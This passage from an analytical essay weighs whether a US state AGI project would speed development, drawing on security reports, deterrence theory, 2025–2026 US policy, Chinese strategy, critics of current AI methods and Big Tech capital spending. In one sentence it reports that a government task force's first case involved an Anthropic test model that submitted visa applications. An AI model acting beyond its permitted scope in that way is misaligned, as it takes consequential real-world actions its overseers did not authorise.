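The most detailed plan for a state project, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), is also the one that relies least on speed. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including laboratory researchers, former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and data-centre executives. They concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher told them of a running joke that his company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all its work.

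They argue that the United States has no lead until it secures the laboratories. National security professionals told them that a race might end with China noticing that an American company is close to superintelligence, stealing what it needs to reproduce the work, quietly sabotaging the company's remaining research, and giving the stolen technology to Chinese firms to finish. In that case faster American progress would help China too, and China might benefit first, because its agencies can spy on American companies and American agencies are not allowed to.

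This evidence is limited because many of the interviewees work in security, where people have the expertise to see threats but also a habit of assuming the worst. The published version also redacts some passages, so readers can't check them. A former OpenAI researcher offered a different explanation for poor security. He guessed that the company knew about the danger and had decided that falling behind in the race would be worse for it than a reprimand from the government.

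Much of what Harris and Harris recommend would take time. They want a new data centre with security built in from the start, because engineers cannot add it afterwards. American data centres rely on Chinese components that could allow spying or sabotage, and moving that production to the United States would take years. They recognise that security competes with speed, so they propose building early to have a secure site ready if superintelligence turns out to be close. Starting early would reduce the delay that security causes, but it would not speed up the research itself.

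Of the three, only the Commission makes speed its main argument, and it gives no estimate of the time saved. Aschenbrenner expects a state project to build computing clusters faster, but his main reasons for supporting one are security and legitimate control. Harris and Harris want one chiefly to prevent theft, sabotage and loss of control. Someone could accept all three arguments and still think that AGI would arrive later under the government than under the companies.

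### How rivals might respond

A further objection comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). It argues that a state cannot openly try to dominate the world through AI and expect its rivals not to interfere, because a rival that thinks it will permanently lose its security has every reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

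They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A threatened state could begin with espionage, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and eventually attack power stations or data centres. A large government project would be a conspicuous target, since satellites can see big data centres and the power plants that feed them. Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning to warn of pre-emptive attacks, but Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of attack can keep the peace, because it gives every state a reason not to start such a project.

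Rivals can sabotage companies too, and company data centres probably have weaker defences, so only the extra risk from government involvement counts against a state project's speed. Suppose a project would save one year if nobody interfered, and a successful attack would set it back by three. It would then be slower than no project if government involvement raised the chance of a successful attack by more than about 33 percentage points.

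Deterrence is harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons, because a training run that amounts to a bid for dominance is much harder to recognise than a missile launch. China might also hesitate to attack an American data centre, even if it were frightened, because the attack could start a war. The deterrence argument is strongest against the kind of project the Commission proposed, which is openly presented as a race.

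### What Washington has done

American officials have been far quicker to invoke the Manhattan Project than to adopt its methods. After Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2", the Energy Department chose four federal sites for AI data centres in July 2025, including Oak Ridge, a site of the original project. The government offered land and access to energy, and sought private companies to build the data centres. This could relieve a shortage of power, but the companies would decide what to train.

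President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform and to train AI models to help with research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials, but it did not make AGI a goal.

The mission's budget of over $5 billion averages about $18 million for each of its 278 projects. Even if the department spent it all in one year, that would be about 4% of the $122 billion that Berg and Ho calculated for a project on the Manhattan scale. Better chips or cheaper energy might eventually help AI developers, but a programme spread across so many projects is very different from a concentrated effort to build AGI.

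In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which comes closer to what Aschenbrenner wanted from the state. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that it calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to guard leading models and data centres against foreign adversaries. Its text also gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomous weapons. A government can therefore provide some of the security in Aschenbrenner's plan without taking charge of the research.

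Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Despite its name, the task force will not function as a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", but officials quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* say the task force will leave risk management mainly to industry.

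The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so its 120 days end in mid-February 2027. It first decided to ask the President's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biology and other dual-use science, and control of the models. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. One of its vice-chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for laboratories to report breaches and other incidents.

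On 3 December members of the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which had signed the White House accord on AI in September. The companies agreed that by the end of the month they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These measures supervise private research, and some may slow it slightly.

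### Ownership, pauses and Congress

Proposals for public ownership of AI are rarely meant to speed up its development. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require the Energy Department to test advanced systems and give Congress options for controlling superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discusses public shareholdings as a way to distribute the wealth that AI creates.

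Other politicians want to slow the industry down. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres, which would limit the computing power that Aschenbrenner's trend depends on.

Even members of Congress who worry about a Chinese AGI programme have asked for information before asking for a rapid US effort to build AGI. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Pentagon set up a team of analysts to track China's progress towards AGI, and would have officials prepare strategies to protect model weights from foreign states.

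The November 2026 elections made oversight more likely. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chips and data centres.

That autumn also brought a partial test of Aschenbrenner's claim about spies. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a Chinese intelligence asset had a close relationship with the chief executive of Nvidia. Nvidia is central to the AI industry, but it makes chips and is not an AGI laboratory, so the case is not quite the one he had in mind. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push in Congress for investigations and stricter export controls, which are ordinary policy tools.

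His forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true. He was right that AI would become a leading concern of national security officials within a few years. But so far they have responded with supervision and security rules and left the companies in charge of the research.

### China, and a warning that officials could not confirm

China's government clearly gives AI heavy support, but there is much less evidence that it has a project to build AGI. In July 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 it set out an "AI Plus" programme to spread existing AI through industry, public services and daily life. Both public documents treat AI mainly as a source of economic growth.

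The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that Chinese state policy and capital support a strategy of releasing models for anyone to download, so that other countries come to depend on them. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report makes a case for American countermeasures, so its findings call for some caution. If the committee is right, China has been following the leaders cheaply and giving the results away, which would be unusual for a country secretly racing to build AGI.

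Harris and Harris are more worried by Chinese infrastructure spending, which they put at about $250 billion and say could be a first decisive move towards a national superintelligence strategy. The figure uses purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China. It probably refers to the Bank of China's promise in January 2025 to provide at least one trillion yuan to the AI industry over five years, worth less than $140 billion at market exchange rates. The adjustment makes sense for wages and buildings, but it exaggerates how many imported chips the money can buy. Bank finance for a whole industry is also weak evidence of a single project with a single goal.

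Language adds to the confusion. In April 2023, the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence", which suggests an attempt to match the human mind, or "general-purpose AI", which could describe any chatbot that handles a variety of tasks.

Such uncertainty can cause alarm. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sam Altman of OpenAI had told American officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". The officials found no evidence of one. They depended on people in the industry for expert advice, and an AI company stands to gain if the government believes it is in a race. Even an honest adviser can mislead officials, because someone who expects a race will tend to believe rumours of one. However, the lack of evidence does not prove that there was no project, since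 a well-kept secret would also leave none.

A single rumour can have a large effect if officials count it twice. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that China is secretly building a superintelligence and would succeed, and that a warning is twice as likely if this is true as if it is false. One warning raises their estimate to about 9.5%. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States builds only if that estimate exceeds its own 10% risk of losing control, so one warning is not quite enough. If officials then hear the same rumour from another company and treat it as independent evidence, their estimate rises to about 17%, and the United States starts to build.

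Chinese officials could make the same mistake about the United States. The American government has renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence", set up a Super Intelligence Force under its chief of intelligence, and compared a $5 billion research programme to the Manhattan Project. None of these is a state project to build AGI, but they would give Chinese officials better grounds for suspecting one than American officials had in 2017.

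## The case that money cannot replace missing theory

A government that fears a rival's secret AGI project assumes that such a project could succeed. Some critics doubt that even the richest state could carry one out, because nobody has a theory of intelligence that engineers could use to decide what to build.

### Five differences from the Manhattan Project

Halina and Martin (2019), in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, first object that physicists had done the hard scientific work before the bomb project started. By 1942 the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and its staff had to add very little. According to Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, physicists had worked out the essentials of fission by about the summer of 1942, and the biggest obstacle from then on was separating the isotopes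 of uranium. Niels Bohr thought this impossible unless the whole United States became one giant factory, but a rich country can pay for factories.

According to Halina and Martin, AI researchers had no comparable foundation in 2019. Scientists did not know what principles produce intelligence in animals or machines, and could not even explain how animals learn flexibly and reason about the world. A government could settle for systems that each do one thing well, such as driving a car, but these would be separate projects with different aims, and each would need its own case for a crash programme.

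The bomb was also a tightly constrained problem. Enough of the right kind of atom in a small enough space will explode, so the engineers had to work out how to pack the atoms together. They had to separate uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238 and produce enough plutonium. They also had to find another way to detonate the plutonium, because the simple method of joining two pieces works only for uranium. After the first test, everyone on the project knew they had succeeded. Halina and Martin saw no such list of problems for AGI, and no agreement on how anyone would recognise it.

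A well-understood problem can still be hard to budget for. When Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, won Roosevelt's approval to expand the atomic bomb project, he guessed it would cost $400 million. That was a fifth of the final cost, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk*. More money covered the shortfall, but it would not have supplied a missing principle of physics.

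Halina and Martin's other objections concern people, money and fear. Refugees from Europe had joined a young generation of American physicists, and the war allowed the government to conscript nearly all of them into the Manhattan Project. AI experts work for competing companies, and many would be aghast if a government locked them away in a remote laboratory. The bomb cost about $30 billion in 2019 money, far more than any government was offering for an AI project. The project's scientists also feared that Hitler might get a bomb first, though the German project turned out to be nowhere near building one.

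These objections have lost force since 2019. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Anthropic alone now spends more on compute and infrastructure in a year than the whole Manhattan Project cost. Fear of losing a race has also grown in Washington, and the German case shows that such fear can drive a programme even when it is mistaken. A government can raise its budget, and perhaps gather the experts, but it cannot produce an understanding of intelligence on demand. The case against a crash programme therefore rests on the missing principles and the lack of an agreed goal. Even on these points, Halina and Martin say only that crash funding would be "a much riskier investment" when the principles are unknown or in flux, not that it would be hopeless.

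Halina and Martin see one real likeness between the Manhattan Project and AI development: building a technology is different from managing it well. In the Franck Report, a group of nuclear physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb militarily and foresaw much of the arms race that followed. The government used it anyway. Halina and Martin expect AI researchers to have as little control over their products. They prefer to compare the technology itself to the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and which needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. If AI develops like that, a Manhattan Project-style effort would have no obvious endpoint.

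### No theory, no project

Kristinn Thórisson, the founding director of the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, wrote *Laughable Madness* within two months of the US-China Commission's November 2024 call for an AGI programme. He argues that such a project "will never work" without a proper theory of intelligence.

Thórisson holds that a theory must explain the mechanisms behind a phenomenon, cover all aspects of it, and be detailed enough to yield testable predictions. By that standard, he thinks, most existing accounts of intelligence are "proto-theories at best". Today's neural networks descend from a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that greatly simplified how neurons work, and they took about 70 years to become useful. Thórisson compares an AGI Manhattan Project to a huge programme of alchemy in the 1100s, when alchemists had impressive equipment but did not know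 what matter was made of.

Physicists have since turned other elements into gold, in tiny amounts and at great expense, but only after they understood the atomic nucleus. This supports Thórisson's point. The comparison with alchemy is weaker in another way, because AI developers can measure whether a new model does more than the old one, while alchemists had no reason to think they were getting closer to gold. Those measurements may reflect something other than intelligence, but that needs a separate argument.

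Thórisson told MIT Technology Review that a valid test for AGI would measure whether a system can learn autonomously, innovate, pursue new objectives, and explain, predict and simulate things. If developers reached that standard by enlarging current systems, they would show that his kind of theory was unnecessary. In *New IIIM Report*, Thórisson (2026) makes another testable claim, that current AI cannot yet take the jobs of a large part of the population because most tasks need more than statistical information. He has a stake in the debate because his own team is developing a rival approach called AERA. Most people who say that something is missing have a similar stake, because they usually have a candidate for it.

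### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta to develop "world models" at his start-up AMI, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). A world model is an internal representation of how things work that a system can use to predict what will happen next. LeCun said at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026 that large language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

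His alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA system turns what it observes into a compact description and learns to predict the description of what it has not seen, rather than the next piece of text. If shown a glass falling off a table, it would ideally predict that the glass will break without having to predict where each splinter lands.

LeCun supports this by comparing the data that language models and children take in, as Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (fragments of text), or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes of visual information a second, which comes to roughly 115 terabytes. The child has therefore taken in more data than the model, and nearly all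 of it shows how the physical world behaves.

The arithmetic is less decisive than it looks. Much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, so the useful information may be much less than the raw total. People blind from birth become fully intelligent without any visual data, although they learn from touch, sound and movement. Developers can also train models on images and video as well as text, so a shortage of visual data would not by itself require a new theory.

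LeCun's claim can be tested if it means that no system trained mainly to predict text, however large, will handle unfamiliar physical situations as well as a small child does. Researchers could put such a model in control of a robot and give it simple chores in a house it has never encountered. Success would be strong evidence against his claim, but failure would be harder to interpret because the robot's hands might be at fault. He has also predicted that an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge eventually, but not within three years of his lecture, so not before September 2029.

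He does not think money is useless. He told his Paris audience that the large AI companies are all stuck on the dominant approach because each fears falling behind if it leaves. If so, a government could help by funding the approaches that companies neglect. That would be a programme of basic research, very different from the trillion-dollar computing cluster that Aschenbrenner wants.

François Chollet, who co-founded the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, has even said that heavy spending can delay AGI. On a podcast in 2024, he claimed that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He reasoned that language models had drawn money away from other approaches. The figure is a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had acted differently. But the mechanism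 is plausible, and a state project that hired most of the remaining researchers to enlarge existing models would draw still more resources away from the alternatives.

### Marcus and the question of reliability

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thinks that neural networks need help from symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols according to explicit rules, as ordinary software does. In his view, networks learn well from examples but produce plausible output that is not always true. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) describes a November 2026 interview in which he said that AI companies have quietly accepted his point since late 2023. He argued that they now surround their models with conventional programs while telling investors the simpler story that bigger models are enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended something close to that story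 in February, saying that clever new methods matter less than computing power, data and length of training.

A model's harness is the software around it, which selects the information the model receives, carries out its requests and returns the results. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which contained more than 500,000 lines of code. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model generates a request and the program carries it out.

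That percentage shows how much conventional software the product needs, but not how much of its ability comes from that software, because a model is a file of numbers with no lines of code to count. A fairer test keeps the model fixed and changes the harness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, and 99% with a different harness, according to results Marcus quotes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Methods outside the model can clearly matter a good deal.

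While solving the puzzles, Astra also wrote compact symbolic descriptions of each environment, recording for example the lengths of moving parts and what each control did. Marcus found this "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that build symbolic world models. He still thought the main question was how robust the ability is, and he suspected the model would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

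If Marcus is right about how companies improved their products, his evidence weakens the case against a sprint. It would mean that developers found part of the missing component through ordinary engineering, under commercial pressure and without a theory of intelligence. A well-funded state project could presumably have done the same. His argument then depends on whether more engineering will also make the systems reliable. In November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus acknowledged an argument that things are improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions investors are spending. That doubt is about financial returns, which might not matter to a government that wanted AGI for military reasons.

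Marcus has turned his doubts into a bet. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks based on Marcus's criteria for AGI and for matching leading humans. If a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, so Marcus could take the bet even if he thought he would probably lose.

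*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In September 2026, he knew of no AI that had done any of them. However, Marcus is a party to the bet, which is still open, and if some of the tasks require the ability of leading humans, most people would fail them too.

These critics disagree about what is missing. LeCun wants world models that learn from observation, Marcus wants symbols and rules, and Thórisson wants a theory first. Their disagreement suggests that AGI still lacks the agreed list of sub-problems that Levin and Maas look for. But it also gives a government several approaches to try at once, as Scherer's calculation of parallel research requires. Suppose there are three approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of leading to AGI after eight years of work. The chance that at least one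 succeeds is about 27%. Trying them together would take eight years, instead of up to 24 if they were tried one after another. Money would save time in this example, but the programme would still probably fail, and officials could not promise a date.

### One cheap insight

Halina, Martin and Thórisson would accept that a mature theory might one day give engineers plenty to do. But AGI may instead depend on one insight that is cheap to put into practice, in which case a large project might also do little to help. Levin and Maas imagine such a scenario, in which no runway ever appears. AI systems would keep improving at about the present rate, without a roadmap, until someone had that insight.

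Nick Bostrom discusses the same possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thinks a system with many parts that need careful tuning would probably require a large project, but that an individual or small team might build one that depends on getting a few basic principles right. He adds that a small project is more likely to make the final breakthrough if most earlier work is public. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends a stronger version in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He argues that the brain uses a fairly simple learning method that AI researchers have yet to discover, and that whoever finds it could build superintelligence with little further research and far less computing power than language models need.

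Levin and Maas think this outcome would be surprising but concede that nobody could rule it out beforehand, because the only proof would be the sudden appearance of AGI. That makes it a poor basis for planning. If a government believed it, it would have no reason to build huge data centres and no way to tell whether the insight was a month or 50 years away.

Money might still help, because a government can pay more people to look for an insight even if it cannot divide that insight among a thousand engineers. Suppose 1,000 researchers are looking, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it in any year. The average wait would be ten years. With 10,000 researchers, it would fall to one year. If nine in ten of the newcomers repeated what others were trying, the average wait would still fall to about five years.

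The example favours a large project, because it assumes that every researcher is equally likely to find the insight. If only a few people have the right background, or if the insight depends on a future discovery in neuroscience, most of the extra researchers would not improve the odds. Secrecy could also hurt, since the person who is one step from the answer may be outside the project and unable to read its results. On this view, small grants to many independent groups make more sense than a centralised project like Los Alamos.

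### Machines that came before their theory

The main reply to all these critics is that people have often built useful machines without understanding why they worked. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. By then steam had transformed mining and manufacturing, and trains were running across Britain.

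This is a good answer to Thórisson. A steam engineer in 1750 had no theory by his standard, and alchemy is only one example of what people attempt without one. AI developers may be closer to the engine builders than to the alchemists, since they have machines that work and can tell when a change improves them. The builders did know some useful science, such as that the atmosphere exerts pressure, but AI developers also know a fair amount about how to train a network, even if they cannot explain what intelligence is.

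The reply does not show that such progress can be hurried. James Watt patented the separate condenser in 1769, 57 years after Newcomen's engine. Newcomen's design wasted fuel because it heated and cooled the same cylinder at every stroke. Watt condensed the steam in a second vessel, so the main cylinder could stay hot. A king who wanted better engines in 1712 could have ordered a hundred, but they would all have been Newcomen engines. Perhaps one of the extra builders would have noticed the waste sooner. But nobody could have scheduled the invention of the condenser, because nobody knew it was the next step.

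Neural networks were also engineered ahead of theory, and progress was slow. By Thórisson's account, they took about 70 years to go from a simple model of the neuron to a useful product. A planned sprint would have to fit that kind of trial and error into a few years.

Trial and error has a better chance with software than it had with engines, because an AI researcher can test many ideas at once on small models, while an engine builder might wait months to see whether a change worked. A sprint also wouldn't need a full explanation of intelligence if developers had a dependable rule linking spending to ability, as Aschenbrenner believes they do. LeCun and Marcus would answer that such a rule describes only the kind of system it was derived from. If that system lacks an essential part, more money will produce better versions of it sooner, but someone will still have to think of the missing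 part.

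## The case that companies are already running the sprint

Even if current methods lack nothing essential, a state project could come too late to save much time. Companies read the same research as governments and stand to profit from acting on it. If there is a clear path to AGI, they may have found it first and already be pursuing it at full speed, which is roughly what the Energy Secretary implied by calling the existing race "Manhattan Project 2". A government that joined them now would add money to a field that already has plenty.

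### Company spending beside the bomb and Apollo

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capital spending figures that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta give investors. Capital spending pays for lasting assets such as buildings and chips. In January 2026 the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion that year, and by the end of October they had raised that to $720–740 billion. They spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

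FRED's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* put American GDP at an annual rate of $32.5 trillion in the second quarter. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), it then grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars, which brings it to about $33.0 trillion. The four companies' plans are about 2.2% of that. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, would be about $132 billion, and the companies' plans are five and a half times that amount. At their third-quarter pace, the companies would spend $132 billion in about eight weeks.

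The four companies are also spending nearly three times the share of GDP that Apollo took at its peak, even by the higher of two estimates. Berg and Ho give the higher estimate, 0.8%, which is twice the share that Levin and Maas use but covers the whole of NASA.

Individual companies are reaching this scale too. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That would be about 0.8% of GDP, although plans this large are often delayed.

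The comparison exaggerates the companies' effort in some ways. Their totals cover spending worldwide, and much AI investment within the United States goes on imported goods, as Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out. The 2.2% therefore measures scale and doesn't mean that the country devotes that share of its own output to data centres. Some of the money also has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and Amazon also builds warehouses. But capital spending leaves out most of the cost of research, such as salaries, whereas the bomb's budget covered scientists as well as factories.

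The totals also leave out some AI spending, because companies rent many of their data centres. Meta owns only 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, and it will lease the buildings once they are ready. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, most of which will not appear in its capital spending for 2026.

A more serious difficulty is that the Manhattan Project had one purpose, while companies use many of their chips to run finished models for customers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their capital spending goes towards developing more general systems. But if only 18% of the four companies' capital spending did, it would match the Manhattan Project's peak share.

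### What ten times more would now mean

Levin and Maas define a sprint as an effort with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. Its cost now depends heavily on what counts as an existing project. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic, Amazon's plan to spend $220 billion in 2026, and $730 billion for the four companies together.

| Existing project | Spending per year | Ten times as much | A hundred times as much |
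|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | $40 billion | 1.2% of GDP | 12% of GDP |
| Amazon's capital spending | $220 billion | 6.7% of GDP | 67% of GDP |
| Capital spending of all four companies | $730 billion | 22% of GDP | 221% of GDP |

If the whole industry counts as the existing project, a sprint is no longer realistic. Spending ten times as much would take more than a fifth of US GDP, and spending a hundred times as much would take more than twice US GDP. If the existing project is a single developer such as Anthropic, a frightened government could still pay for ten times that developer's spending.

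AGI will presumably come from one team, so a state project would bring it forward only by outdoing the leading team. The industry's combined resources overstate what any one team can use, because rival companies repeat much of each other's work. The combined figure still matters somewhat, because companies learn from one another's papers, products and former employees.

Much of the extra computing power would have to come from the companies. Berg and Ho estimate that combining their chips would give one project four to five times the computing power available to the largest existing one. A government would then have to roughly double that pool to reach a factor of ten, or make it 20 to 25 times bigger to reach a factor of 100.

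A state's main advantage would therefore now be the authority to gather other people's resources in one place, whereas in 2020 it was money on a scale that companies could not match. Berg and Ho's figures already suggested this in 2025. Spending at Apollo's share of GDP came to $244 billion a year, about what Nvidia was on course to earn from selling AI hardware to American companies anyway.

### What the companies' behaviour is evidence of

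In 2020, Levin and Maas took AI laboratories' modest budgets as a sign that the runway had not yet appeared. Anyone who found that argument persuasive should treat today's large budgets as evidence that it now has.

This spending is weaker evidence of a sprint if companies would spend as much without pursuing AGI. They would probably still spend a lot, because AI can be profitable without being general. Microsoft's Azure cloud division grew by 48% in the third quarter, and Google's cloud division more than doubled its sales, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, defended his company's spending by predicting that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald also counts no references to superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's calls with investors. Executives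 may believe in AGI and prefer not to discuss it with shareholders, but in public they justify the spending by the prospect of selling computing power.

Ordinary demand can greatly weaken spending as evidence that the runway has appeared. Someone might think there is a 30% chance that it has, and that spending on this scale would be 90% likely if so. If the same spending would be only 10% likely otherwise, seeing it should raise their estimate to 79%. If ordinary demand made the spending 60% likely even without the runway, their estimate should rise only to 39%.

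The spending is better evidence that companies are in a hurry. Jassy told analysts that it "might be more convenient" to spread the investment over 25 years, but that the opportunity did not allow it. That makes the spending look like a crash programme, but doesn't show that it will lead to AGI.

The companies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each has reason to copy the others. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites research showing that competition for future profits can lead to exceptionally large investments even when the outcome is very uncertain.

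### If the boom ends

The companies' capital spending is also outgrowing the cash their operations generate. Oracle and the four largest spenders used 38% of their operating cash flow for capital spending in 2020 and 69% in 2025. In 2026 they expect to use 113%, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026), and Oracle's spending will be more than twice its cash flow. The five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh warns that they are also turning to leases, joint ventures and private credit, which hide some of the obligations and spread losses to other investors if demand is lower than expected.

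Shareholders have noticed how much companies are spending. In late October Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day after it reported slower advertising growth and kept its spending plans unchanged.

A crash would not prove the companies wrong about AGI. Many nineteenth-century investors lost their money on railways that went on carrying trains for generations. AI services could also repay the whole investment without any of them ever becoming general. Share prices reflect expected profits, which are only loosely connected with whether engineers know how to build AGI.

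A crash would, however, change how much time a state project could save. If companies are six years from AGI and a state project would take five, the project saves one year. If a crash delays the companies by three years and the state can still finish in five, the project saves four. The government might even be able to buy chips and hire staff cheaply. But it would have to act quickly, since Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last only six years, and a smaller industry would leave fewer new chips to pool.

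Even without a crash, private spending cannot keep growing at its recent rate. At 84% a year, the four companies' spending would rise from 2.2% to about 7.5% of GDP in two years if GDP stayed the same. Bank of America expects slower growth. LaC News24 reports that the bank's estimate for the largest cloud companies is up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, which would exceed their cash flow by about $163 billion. At some point investors may refuse to pay for the next step even though the engineers still think it would work. A government that can tax and borrow might then have more to offer than it has in 2026, which would weaken the claim that the state has come too late.

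### What a state could add

The companies cannot always buy what they lack. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late in providing data-centre capacity. A government might have been able to help with that delay even without offering money.

Electricity is the clearest example. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the data centre and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. The power infrastructure is only about 5% of the cost, but the rest is useless without it. A government could therefore bring the whole campus into use sooner by speeding up permits and grid connections.

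Berg and Ho say that power plants larger than three gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. They suggest that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry for national defence, to prioritise orders for generating equipment, and that it could also requisition electricity from existing plants. They calculate that enlarging a planned site at Homer City, Pennsylvania, to run a 7.4-gigawatt cluster would take about 6% of the state's generating capacity. The government could help less with assembling the cluster itself. The AI company xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, and Berg and Ho say that 16 months would normally be very impressive.

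The same law might allow a government to pool the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that the President can control the distribution of materials and services essential for national defence. Read literally, the law could give a state project so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a leading model, even if the companies remained in private hands. But she adds that people dispute whether pooling chips this way would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. A long legal fight could use up much of the time pooling was meant to save.

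Most of those chips are already in use. Amazon's cloud division took in $46 billion in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua, and Azure took in $33.2 billion. If a government moved that capacity into AGI research, it would have to replace the income that helps pay for the next generation of chips. If it took only part of the capacity, the research would have fewer chips.

A merged project could also share research that companies now keep secret. If four developers have each found a different way to make training 1.2 times as efficient, and the methods can be combined, a project using all four would train 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, times as efficiently. That is about 1.7 times the efficiency each developer has alone. If they have all found the same method, sharing it adds nothing. Researchers often move between companies and take ideas with them, so the true gain is probably somewhere in between.

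A state could also protect the laboratories from spies, as both Aschenbrenner and Harris and Harris want. That could preserve an American lead, but it would do little to make AGI arrive sooner.

### What centralising could cost

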